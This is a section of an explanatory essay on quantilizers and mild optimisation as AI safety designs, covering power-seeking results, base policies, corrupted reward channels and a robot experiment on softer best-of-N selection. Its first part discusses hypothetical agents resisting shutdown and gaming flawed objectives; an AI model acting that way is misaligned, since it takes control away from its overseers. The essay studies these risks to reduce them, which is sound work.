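### Power-seeking and the need for a safe base policy

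*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies its results to quantilizers, among other decision rules. Roughly, if one choice leaves many more outcomes open than another, these rules favour the first for most possible objectives. Staying switched on is one such choice, since an agent that is off can achieve very little.

The quantilizer's limit still applies, but it may not be strict enough. If people in the agent's position would resist being switched off once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could resist up to 10% of the time. If they would resist once in a million times, it could resist at most once in 10,000.

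The same reasoning partly answers Armstrong's argument that a satisficing agent may turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI points out that maximising is a good way to meet a target but not necessarily to quantilize. If people almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either.

Both replies need a base policy that very rarely takes dangerous actions. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody has inspected the one you pick. It then asks where a trustworthy base policy would come from. The obvious answer is to imitate people, but an imperfect imitation can make mistakes that no person would. If a model gives such a mistake a probability of one in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may make it once in 100 choices.

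An agent can sometimes quantilise without using human behaviour as its base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that explores every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward reaches a threshold. Suppose there are 100 states with rewards from 0 to 1, and one has a false reading. The threshold is then 0.9. If at least ten states appear to reach it, at least 90% of them really do, so the expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A maximiser might settle in the false state and get nothing. But this agent has to visit every state first, which is acceptable only if none of them does lasting harm.

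### The cost in performance

When an agent's proxy is accurate, the best-scoring plan is the best plan, so limiting optimisation reduces the agent's performance. A quantilizer also cannot find a good plan that its base policy would never produce. It is uncertain how much such limits reduce performance in practice. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that most of the designs it discusses for reducing the gaming of flawed objectives had not been tested in frontier systems, with myopic training and approval as the notable exception. It calls for more experiments to measure how much performance these designs lose and whether they can compete.

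A mild limit on optimisation can improve performance when the proxy is flawed, as it did for the robots that Khattar and colleagues tested with a faulty simulator. Their softer version of best-of-N scaled the scores of 75 candidate actions, then sampled one with probability proportional to e<sup>β × score</sup>. A higher β makes the method more likely to pick the top-scoring action.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, soft choice | Episodes with violations, top score | Episodes with violations, soft choice |
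|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. Very soft selection (β = 0.5) lost most of the benefit. The improvements are modest and may partly reflect chance, since each figure comes from 600 episodes and the table shows favourable settings from the four tested. No single β was best for every type of error, so a designer would need some idea of how the simulator is wrong to choose β.

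Another approach is to penalise responses that look unusual. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts from each response's score a penalty that should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones. However, an excellent but unusual response loses as much as an exploit unless the penalty differs between the two.
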